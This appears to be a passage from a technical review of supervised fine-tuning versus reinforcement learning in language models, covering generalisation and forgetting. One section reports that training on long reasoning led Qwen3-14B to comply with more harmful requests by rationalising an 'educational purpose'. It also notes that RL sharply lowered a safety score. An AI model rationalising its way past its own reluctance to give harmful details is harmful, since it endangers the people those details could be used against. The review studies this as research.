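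Smaller models benefited less. On science, the same eight passes raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 37.5% to 48.5% and the 4-billion one from 14.6% to 37.9%, but lowered the 1.7-billion one from 14.3% to 9.4%. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest model's science answers still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training, so it had evidently never got past the early stage of writing at length without concluding. When it trained on the solutions without the thinking, it scored 27.1%, which is about the same as guessing but means that it did answer.

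Recovery was also incomplete in some other model families. Granite-4.1-8B's science score fell from 31.6% to 9.6% before rising to 50.2%, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and had recovered only to 42.3% when training ended. The claim that SFT needs more time holds well for reasoning but less well for instruction following, where the earlier studies had found the most damage.

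### A cost in safety

Training on longer reasoning also made the models easier to misuse. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. The model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training, 23.3% after training on the write-ups without thinking, and 53.7% after training on the full reasoning. Both training sets had the same problems and solutions, and none were about anything harmful.

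The trained model often began with a warning, justified the task by supposing it had an educational purpose, and then gave the harmful details. A simple phrase detector found this kind of rationalising in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without thinking and 67.3% after training with it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own reluctance as one. The result shows that training on mathematics can transfer unwanted behaviour. The researchers did not run the same test on models trained with RL, so the result can't show whether RL would have avoided the problem.

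### As many responses as RL

RL also trains on more text than SFT in most comparisons, because it samples several responses to each problem. Hou and colleagues tested SFT with the same number of responses per problem. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem, which raised its average score on twelve reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they drew demonstrations from two sources, Qwen3-14B and the RL-trained model.

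The first SFT dataset contained one correct response for each problem that the source could solve, about 15,000 in total. SFT on this dataset matched RL in mathematics but not on the other tasks. The second dataset kept only the 10,000 or so problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. SFT on this smaller set transferred better, so some of the harder demonstrations had apparently hurt transfer.

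That fits an explanation from research on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better than SFT?* (2026), Lu, Feng and colleagues attribute part of RL's better generalisation to its implicit selection of medium-difficulty problems. This selection follows from the GRPO formula. If a share p of the n responses in a group is correct, the absolute values of all n advantages add up to 2n√(p(1 − p)). For eight responses, the total is 8 when four are correct, 5.3 when one or seven are, and 0 when all or none are. SFT includes problems the model can't yet approach in the dataset like any others, and their unfamiliar tokens produce a larger loss.

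Next, Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct responses for each problem as RL had seen, 39,623 in total, which brought it close to RL. To match RL's total number of responses, they then added 98,641 with wrong answers, so that 71% of the demonstrations were wrong. SFT improved again, even though ordinary SFT makes every one of those wrong responses more likely. The researchers suggest that wrong solutions still contain many correct steps.

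Extra computation does not explain the improvement, since three passes through the correct responses took nearly as many updates as training on the full set and gave worse results. A difference in scale may explain why the other experiment found that repetition beats new examples. That experiment processed only about 20,000 examples, each a long piece of reasoning by a much larger model, and the model in training may have needed several passes to fit them. With nearly seven times as many examples, new responses could help more than repeated ones.

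The source of the responses mattered even more than their number, as the averages on the twelve tasks show:

| Share of responses from the RL-trained model (rest from Qwen3-14B) | One response per problem | RL's full budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| 0% | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Hou and colleagues' results support the claim that SFT with the best mixture generalises as well as RL, but not their conclusion that it generalises better. Its lead of 0.6 points is no larger than the standard error, which accounts only for the choice of test questions because each score comes from a single training run. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the lead was 0.1 points.

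The averages also depend heavily on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge questions with up to ten options, and its variant MMLU-Pro+. With one response per problem from Qwen3-14B, the SFT model scored 1.1% and 0.8% on them, far below chance, while the RL model scored 45.7% and 31.8%. Most of the SFT model's answers must have been missing or unreadable to the scoring program. Without those two tests, the RL model averages 44.7 and the SFT model 41.7. A mixture with 70% of its responses from the RL-trained model reaches 44.5, even with one response per problem. Much of the gap that the larger datasets closed may therefore have come from answers that weren't in the expected form.

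Hou and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of larger datasets to rare solution methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each response, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, which produced a list of 138. A few methods dominate, and larger datasets include more of the others. When they removed responses with rare methods from the training data, the model used such methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro instead of 550, and reached a correct answer with them 40 times instead of 108. Training on rare methods therefore makes a model use them more. The fall in correct answers is harder to interpret, because MMLU-Pro is one of the two tests on which the SFT models often failed to give a usable answer.

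They also prove a theorem about a very small transformer with one attention layer. Every question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own cue in the prompt, representing a hint towards one method. The link between each cue and its answer is built in before training, which changes only how much the model attends to each cue. One answer per question is common in the SFT data and the rest are rare. Training prompts contain a mixture of cues, so attending to the common answer's cue is enough. Each test prompt contains only one type of cue, so a model that has learned to ignore that cue will fail.

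After one training step, RL's error is at most on the order of 1/K³ whichever cue appears. SFT does equally well on answers that make up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations for a question, but on answers with a share of 1/K or less, it is right at most half the time. Because the shares add up to 1, at most six answers can reach the higher threshold when K is 1,000. The theorem depends on these shares, and collecting more responses from the same source doesn't change their expected values. Hou and colleagues nevertheless take the result as support for larger datasets, which cover more methods.

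In this model, RL starts with no preference among the correct answers and follows the exact average gradient, so it never has to find a rare answer by sampling. A real model starts with strong preferences, and RL can then concentrate on the answer that was already most likely, as the four-answer example in the first section showed.

### How much of RL is already in the demonstrations?

A model fine-tuned on demonstrations can learn some of what RL taught the model that wrote them. Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model with RL on the same two games, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and kept only the correct ones as reasoning demonstrations. The verified mathematics data came from Qwen3-32B, and a second version came from DeepSeek-R1, both also trained with RL. The best demonstrations in the study by Hou and colleagues came from RL on the same base model and the same problems. In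 these cases, a verifier had usually removed the wrong solutions before SFT.

The result on varied prompts doesn't have this problem, because ordinary search programs produced those answers and the model still learned to follow new move names. This is good evidence that one much-cited failure of SFT came from the data. But the same kind of demonstration prepared the model less well for harder tests. With varied prompts, Qwen still solved 53% of one-box puzzles on a larger grid, but only 9% of the hardest puzzles and 3% of hands that included a number from 14 to 19. SFT's best results on those last two tests came from training on reasoning from an RL-trained model.

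NuminaMath, the only one of the four datasets for Qwen3-14B that people wrote, was also the only one that lowered the mathematics and science scores. This could mean SFT needs a teacher trained with RL, or just that it needs complete solutions. Long, careful reasoning written by people would help separate the two explanations, but it is expensive to collect and none of these studies included any.

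*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compares SFT directly with GRPO, but the comparison has the same difficulty. With the same base model, problems and number of updates, SFT reached 63.3% on science and 66.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the better of two GRPO runs reached 51.2% and 19.7%. The SFT model learned from a larger model that could already solve the problems, whereas the GRPO model learned from its own attempts. The researchers say the result doesn't establish a general advantage for SFT, since total computation was not equal and GRPO is sensitive to the design of its reward. However, it suggests that for a developer with access to a strong reasoning model, copying that model is the better first step.

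The experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of the amount of data from that of its source. With RL's full budget but no responses from the RL-trained model, SFT averaged 36.7, which was 7.1 points behind RL. Replacing a tenth of the responses with ones from the RL-trained model raised the average to 41.3. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT without these responses trailed RL by only 2.8 points. Qwen3-14B, the other source of responses, is stronger than the RL-trained model, so the RL-trained model's responses must have helped for some other reason. They may have been closer to how the base model already wrote, or may have ended in a format that the tests could parse.

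In Chaudhry's counting experiment, the demonstrations were correct answers sampled from the base model itself, not from an RL-trained model or a stronger teacher. RL still outperformed supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations, even on new problems of the same kind, which required no transfer to a different task.

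## Does it matter that RL learns from the model's own outputs?

In Chaudhry's experiment, SFT used a fixed set of the model's own correct answers, whereas GRPO kept sampling new answers and also made the wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues studied which of these two differences affects forgetting, but did not test changed versions of the new task. They concluded that fresh samples matter and negative examples do not, because a model that learns from its own current outputs stays close to the original model. They call this RL's Razor, the principle that among the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model.

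### Less forgetting at equal accuracy

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. RL used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, with one correct response per problem. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

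A training run that changes the model only slightly learns little and forgets little, so comparing one run of each method could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, then drew a curve through the best trade-offs each method achieved between new-task accuracy and old-task performance. As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. The loss was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial forgetting. In chemistry and tool use, most of the loss occurred as SFT approached its highest accuracy. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

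These curves are a fairer comparison than most, but the SFT data were not the best available. Each problem had only one response, written by another model, and training lasted one or two passes over the data. As the previous section described, models that learn long reasoning often get worse before they recover, so some of the drop in mathematics performance may have been temporary.

### Distance from the original model

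To look for a cause, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs. These would have taken too much compute with language models, so the team used a small network. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 6. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5.

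When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(original‖trained), measured on the digit pictures, the results followed a single curve whichever method or labels they used. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL in the other direction reached an R² of 0.93, and none of their measures of change in the network's weights or internal activations exceeded 0.58. For the language models, the KL(original‖trained) curve had an R² of 0.71.

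They then tested whether SFT would forget less if its labels required less movement. For each picture, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the wrong labels and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Labels drawn from this distribution are called oracle labels, because making them requires knowing every correct answer. SFT on the oracle labels gave a better trade-off than RL. In another run, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. So in this toy task, what the network learned to output mattered more than the algorithm used to train it. Both tests depend on the task having only ten possible labels, and they did not repeat either with a language model.

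### Why the model's own samples keep it close

The theoretical argument treats a whole response as one choice and the reward as 1 or 0. Let S be the set of correct responses and π(S) the probability that the model produces one. If we sample from the model and discard the wrong responses, the rest follow the distribution

q(y) = π(y) / π(S), for y in S

No other distribution with perfect accuracy is closer to the model. For any distribution p that contains only correct responses,

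KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖q) − log π(S)

The last term is the same for every p, and KL(p‖q) is zero only when p equals q.

The policy gradient moves the model towards q. Wrong responses have a reward of 0 and drop out of the average, which leaves

average over π of r(y) × ∇ log π(y) = π(S) × average over q of ∇ log π(y)

The right-hand side is an SFT step on the model's own correct responses, multiplied by the model's success rate. RL repeats this step with samples from the updated model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the repetition leads to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model. Their proof assumes that each round fits q almost exactly and that the policies the model can represent form an exponential family. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the second condition.

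The first condition is also a problem, because real RL takes small gradient steps. The example from the first section, with three correct answers (A, B and C) and one wrong answer (D), shows the effect. All three policies below are 99% accurate.

| | A | B | C | D | KL(new‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Closest possible | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
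| After RL | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| After SFT on A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.10 |

RL ends much closer to its starting point than SFT does, but it doesn't reach the minimum distance because it favours B, the answer that was already most likely. This fits the result with the oracle labels, which did not rule out SFT doing better than RL.

Sampling from the model is also not enough by itself. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses self-distillation. In this method, the model writes the responses, but a copy of it with extra information in the prompt sets the target for each token. The paper proves that training towards these targets changes the model more than the gain in accuracy requires.

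### Fresh samples or negative examples?

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task to separate the source of the responses from the use of wrong ones:

| | Model's own current responses | Fixed responses from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |
| Correct and wrong responses | GRPO | SimPO |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and its 1–0 version gives correct responses a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct response to a wrong one. REINFORCE had nearly the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO resembled SFT. REINFORCE and GRPO, which used the model's own responses, also reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with a smaller KL divergence.

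REINFORCE and GRPO should perform similarly, as they did here, because subtracting the average reward does not change the expected update. Making correct responses more likely already makes the others less likely. The comparison between SFT and SimPO is less conclusive because SimPO's wrong responses came from another model and may have been mistakes that Qwen would rarely make. A fixed set of Qwen's own mistakes would have been a better test. The result also covers only one task.

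Shenfeld and colleagues present the experiment as evidence against *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They describe that paper as crediting negative examples, but it gives a different explanation. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best on each task by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

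However, the SFT learning rate was ten times as high as the RL rate, and SFT learned some tasks better. On questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2%, against 41.3% for GRPO. Another RL algorithm, ReMax, lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 47.5% to 35.4%. Training a model on its own samples evidently doesn't guarantee that it will keep its abilities.

Lai and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the size of its updates. They estimate the risk of forgetting from the squared size of an update, giving more weight to parameters that matter for earlier tasks. Their theorem is

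expected RL risk = variance of the reward × SFT risk + an error term

With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.25, and it is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. But the theorem defines the advantage as the reward minus its mean, whereas GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. The theorem also assumes that the model's own responses affect old abilities about as much as the demonstrations do, which rules out the difference that Shenfeld and colleagues consider decisive.

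In a later version of the paper, Lai and colleagues give a simpler explanation. GRPO makes no reward-based update when every response to a prompt earns the same reward, whereas SFT keeps training on the demonstration. They say that experiments motivated this explanation and that they have not formally proved it. It is compatible with RL's Razor, since skipping unnecessary updates is one way to stay close to the original model.

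Chen and colleagues ran a broader test, training four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, the arithmetic game. They then measured the average drop across the other two tasks, as well as a mathematics test and two safety tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT demonstrations. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the drop on the others, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative drop is an improvement.

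| Model and task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
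| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE caused little forgetting in most cases, but the models often learned much less than with GRPO, so some of these results are weak evidence. The best comparison is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE produced slightly larger gains than SFT and no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Low forgetting therefore doesn't require the penalty or GRPO's way of computing advantages.

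### How fresh must the samples be?

Chen and colleagues also tried Self-SFT, in which the original model writes five responses to each prompt and is then fine-tuned on the correct ones for two epochs. This did not prevent forgetting. After Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on MMLU, its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on the larger model's demonstrations, and 0.3 with GRPO.

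RL's Razor does not easily explain this result. Correct samples from the original model follow q, the closest distribution with perfect accuracy, so on each prompt Self-SFT has the same kind of target as the oracle labels that beat RL in the digit task. Yet Llama ended almost ten times as far from the original model with Self-SFT as with GRPO, at a KL of 39.3 against 4.1. These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, which would have reduced the distance. The likely reason for the gap is that Self-SFT had too few samples. A network can learn the proportions of ten labels from many pictures, but five responses cannot represent everything a language model might write in reply to a prompt, so repeated training on them probably teaches the model those particular responses.

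Fresh samples avoid much of this problem. Once every response to a prompt is correct, the expected update is zero, because it is proportional to the average of ∇ log π over the model's own samples, and that average is zero when probabilities add up to 1. With a fixed set of responses, training keeps changing the model until it produces those responses in the same proportions as the set.

In a third variant, Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new responses before each pass and again trains only on the correct ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on IFEval and MMLU. Iterative-SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. This is strong evidence that the age of the data matters, since Self-SFT used the same loss and the same kind of filter. Sampling is also more efficient, because the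 model can write its responses in one batch per pass. But Iterative-SFT still needs a verifier and repeated sampling, and by the derivation above it is close to RL with a reward of 1 or 0.

SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO. Because GRPO updated the model throughout the run, the saved responses came from versions that gradually moved away from the original model. Such data can be reused, but generating it requires an RL run.

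### Where distance fails to predict forgetting

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across 18 results from their two smallest models, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues' figure was 0.71, but they fitted a curve, so the comparison is inexact. Pooling tasks also weakens the relationship because KL was far larger on Countdown than on MMLU, but taking the logarithm of KL raises the correlation only to 0.62.

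GRPO had the smallest KL and forgot the least in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two kinds of SFT, though, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six. KL therefore reliably separated RL from SFT but was a poor guide to which kind of SFT was better, which someone designing a new SFT loss would need to know.

Other studies also found exceptions. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger KL correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation used only six results. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured drift differently and compared two runs with almost identical drift, 0.01093 and 0.01092. The SFT run had a retention ratio of 0.83, while the run that trained on the model's own outputs had a ratio of 0.95.

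The theory gives a reason to expect exceptions. *TMS* (2026) proves that a model's average score on old tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most the average of √(2 × KL), with KL measured on prompts from those tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task instead, because nobody can list everything a model could do before. Their measure works only to the extent that changes on new prompts carry over to old ones, and they say they cannot explain how this happens.

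Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the same point and argue that earlier experiments understated forgetting. Lai and colleagues, for example, used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five newer tasks in sequence, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. GSPO in the table is a variant of GRPO that clips updates for whole responses instead of individual tokens.

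| Method | Accuracy just after training on each task | Accuracy after all five tasks | Other benchmarks (59.5% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

RL still forgot less than SFT, but it lost a substantial 11 to 14 points on earlier tasks, possibly because the new tasks required larger changes in behaviour. A simulation by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. They represented old and new behaviour as two bell curves and trained a model that also had two. RL moved one of the model's curves to the new target and left the other largely intact, whereas SFT took probability away from the old behaviour. As the new target moved further away, RL began to forget too. The simulation favours RL in one respect, because only RL's target included the old behaviour.

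*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* reports a related result for RL with such a target. When the old and new behaviours overlap very little, the pressure to change an old behaviour that is already correct is exponentially small.

Models trained with RL on unfamiliar tasks do not always forget what they knew. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* tested jigsaw puzzles, which were reportedly absent from pretraining data, and found that models learned them slowly with RL but kept their prior knowledge, while models trained with SFT learned quickly and forgot. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) likewise found that robot-control models forgot little when they learned tasks in sequence through RL, but forgot a lot when trained with SFT instead. The evidence that RL causes less forgetting than SFT is stronger than the evidence that it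 causes none.

### The effect of the learning rate

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that fresh samples matter. It studies distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Either model can write the text on which they are compared, so the researchers could change only the source of the text. They used students with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tasks in medicine, science and arithmetic.

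In the main experiments with Llama models, the learning rate affected forgetting much more than the source of the training text did. The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In a more detailed test on Countdown, students that learned from the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less than those that learned from their own.

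This weakens comparisons that used a higher learning rate for SFT, such as those by Lai and colleagues and Huan and colleagues. It weakens the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues less, because they compared the best results from a range of rates, with the same minimum of 10⁻⁵ for both methods on the language tasks. Chen and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for their smallest models, which is high by the standards of this experiment. When they lowered the rate to 10⁻⁵, Self-SFT forgot less but could not reach the same accuracy, even after ten passes.

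Distillation also gives the student more information than ordinary SFT. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, so the student doesn't have to infer the distribution from a few written examples. If SFT causes forgetting because it fits the model too closely to too few responses, distillation removes part of the cause, even when the teacher writes the training text instead of the student.

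### From forgetting to changed rules

Forgetting can explain some of the failures under changed rules. In Chu and colleagues' text navigation task and Lin and colleagues' puzzles, models could follow the new instructions until further SFT made them lose that ability. RL's Razor addresses this kind of forgetting.

Staying close to the original model does not explain why RL improved on the starting checkpoint in the navigation task, because a model can do so without learning anything useful about a new rule. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, for example, penalties for departing from the base model helped less with renamed moves than varied prompts did.

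Piskorz and colleagues tested generalisation more directly. They trained students on Countdown problems with three numbers, then tested them on problems with four. At the lower learning rate, students that had learned from their own text scored 10 to 15% higher than those that had learned from the teacher's. Better learning of the original task does not explain this advantage among students trained with forward KL, because they had scored about equally well on three-number problems whichever model wrote the text. No student received a reward, so this is the clearest evidence here that a model's own outputs can help it generalise. However, after further RL on four-number problems, the strongest models were ones that had first learned from the teacher's text.

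## What does each kind of training change inside the model?

KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting fairly well, but it measures only changes in the model's outputs. Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the model, where the simplest measures explained little. In the digit task of Shenfeld and colleagues, the total size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL did. Some networks forgot even after small weight changes, while others changed a lot without forgetting.

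Their experiments also cast doubt on an earlier claim that RL changes few weights while SFT changes most of them. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so updates as small as RL's are often lost to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well and the updates were no longer sparse. The rank of an update, which is the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix changes, did not distinguish the methods either, because they all produced full-rank updates.

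### Features that appear during SFT

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers try to break the list down into features, which are directions that ideally stand for one concept each. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, did this with a crosscoder, a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature k has a single strength fₖ on a given token, but a separate direction dₖ in each model:

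base model's activations ≈ Σ fₖ × dₖ(base)

trained model's activations ≈ Σ fₖ × dₖ(trained)

The length of the two directions shows which model uses the feature:

specificity = ‖dₖ(trained)‖ / (‖dₖ(base)‖ + ‖dₖ(trained)‖)

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, 1 means only the trained model uses it, and 0 means only the base model does.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used, again with either GRPO or SFT on correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. After either kind of training, most features in the middle layer scored near 0.5. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, and some that were close to 0 because the model had stopped using them. RL produced very few at either extreme. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same contrast.

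The SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL rate, so some of the contrast may come from larger steps. The crosscoder can also exaggerate how many features are new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder with the same kind of sparsity penalty. The penalty can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model still uses the feature weakly. It can also split a concept that both models share into a separate feature for each. Most of the features that seemed unique to the chat model had one of these problems. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a different sparsity method for this reason. The flaw applies to both the SFT and RL crosscoders of Shi and colleagues, so it casts more doubt on the number of new features than on the difference between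 the methods.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) avoids the problem by using a dictionary trained before fine-tuning and then frozen. SFT left the activations' overall geometry largely intact but substantially changed which features were active. It even disturbed features for computer code when the training task involved no programming. This supports the finding about SFT using a different method.

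Shi and colleagues also tracked the features over time by training a new crosscoder at each fifth of the training run and listing the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early on, whereas neighbouring RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. They conclude that the features stabilise early in SFT but keep changing in RL.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. Shi and colleagues warn that separately trained crosscoders may learn different features, so feature 2,026 in one need not match feature 2,026 in another. Comparing the lists requires matching the features first, and Shi and colleagues don't describe doing so. RL also produced few features far from 0.5, so many of its top 50 may have been nearly tied, and small random differences would then change their order.

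### Switching features off and amplifying them

RL raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on five tests outside mathematics from 38.0% to 47.8%, while SFT lowered it to 32.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, RL raised the average from 53.7% to 55.6%, and SFT lowered it to 40.8%. To find features behind RL's gains, Shi and colleagues took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the RL model on these questions and met the threshold on all five tests, which left 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger.

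Shi and colleagues then set these features to zero in the RL models and to a fixed high value in the base models. The table shows the resulting percentage-point change in accuracy on the selected questions. They did not use the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test (answer options) | Off in RL model, 4B | Off in RL model, 7B | Amplified in base, 4B | Amplified in base, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
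| OpenBookQA (4) | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA (4 or 5) | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ (4) | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (4) | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (2) | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The choice of questions guarantees the direction of these seemingly large effects. The RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. If amplification merely made the base model guess at random, its score would rise by about 25 points on a test with four options and 50 on PIQA. The gains on the two new tests are no higher than guessing would produce, but the gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are higher, so the features probably help on those two tests.

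Shi and colleagues report no comparison with an equal number of random features, and they do not show whether amplification harms answers that the base model already had right. Their interventions show that these features affect the answers, but not that they form a general mechanism for transfer.

Shi and colleagues also infer that the base model already had the knowledge but failed to use it. That fits the findings of several earlier studies, listed in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), that fine-tuning strengthened or bypassed existing mechanisms and created few new ones.

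### An early peak under the changed rule

Comparing only finished models can miss abilities that appear and disappear during training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated Chu and colleagues' experiments and tested many checkpoints. In the text card game, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did best under the changed rule at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen2.5-7B at checkpoint 120 of 800. Llama won about 17.5% of hands at its peak. Part of the rise came from learning the answer format, which took about 50 checkpoints.

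Accuracy under the changed rule then fell while accuracy under the old rule kept rising. In one run, between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, accuracy fell from 16.2% to 4.7% under the changed rule and rose from 24.8% to 76.1% under the old one. These demonstrations lacked long reasoning, and the pattern is the reverse of the dip and recovery seen when demonstrations include it.

Jin and colleagues also started RL from different points in SFT. The table shows the percentage of hands won in part of their sweep with Qwen and GRPO.

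| SFT checkpoint | Old rule, before RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

The test had 234 hands, so each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points and most individual differences could be due to chance. The full pattern is more convincing because RL helped at all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100 and hurt at all eight outside that range. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to rewards that were too one-sided early and late in SFT. RL's best result only equalled the score that SFT had reached at checkpoint 100.

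Chu and colleagues' comparison therefore depended on which SFT checkpoint they started RL from. An earlier SFT checkpoint might have matched their RL model under the new rule, although it would have played worse under the old one. A developer would need a test with a changed rule to find that checkpoint, because the training loss and the scores on familiar hands keep improving after performance under the new rule peaks.

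The early peak did not appear on public benchmarks. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning with SFT and then with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model's average score on six other tests was highest before SFT, at 55.3. It fell to 51.1 with SFT and rose to 54.6 with RL. The effect of RL varied widely between tests. Instruction following fell from 61.4% to 52.1% with SFT and was still only 52.3% after RL, while RL raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, to 71.4%, above its original 67.1%.

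RL without SFT could do far more harm. The original Qwen model's safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 after 400 steps of GRPO.

### Strengths and directions in the weights

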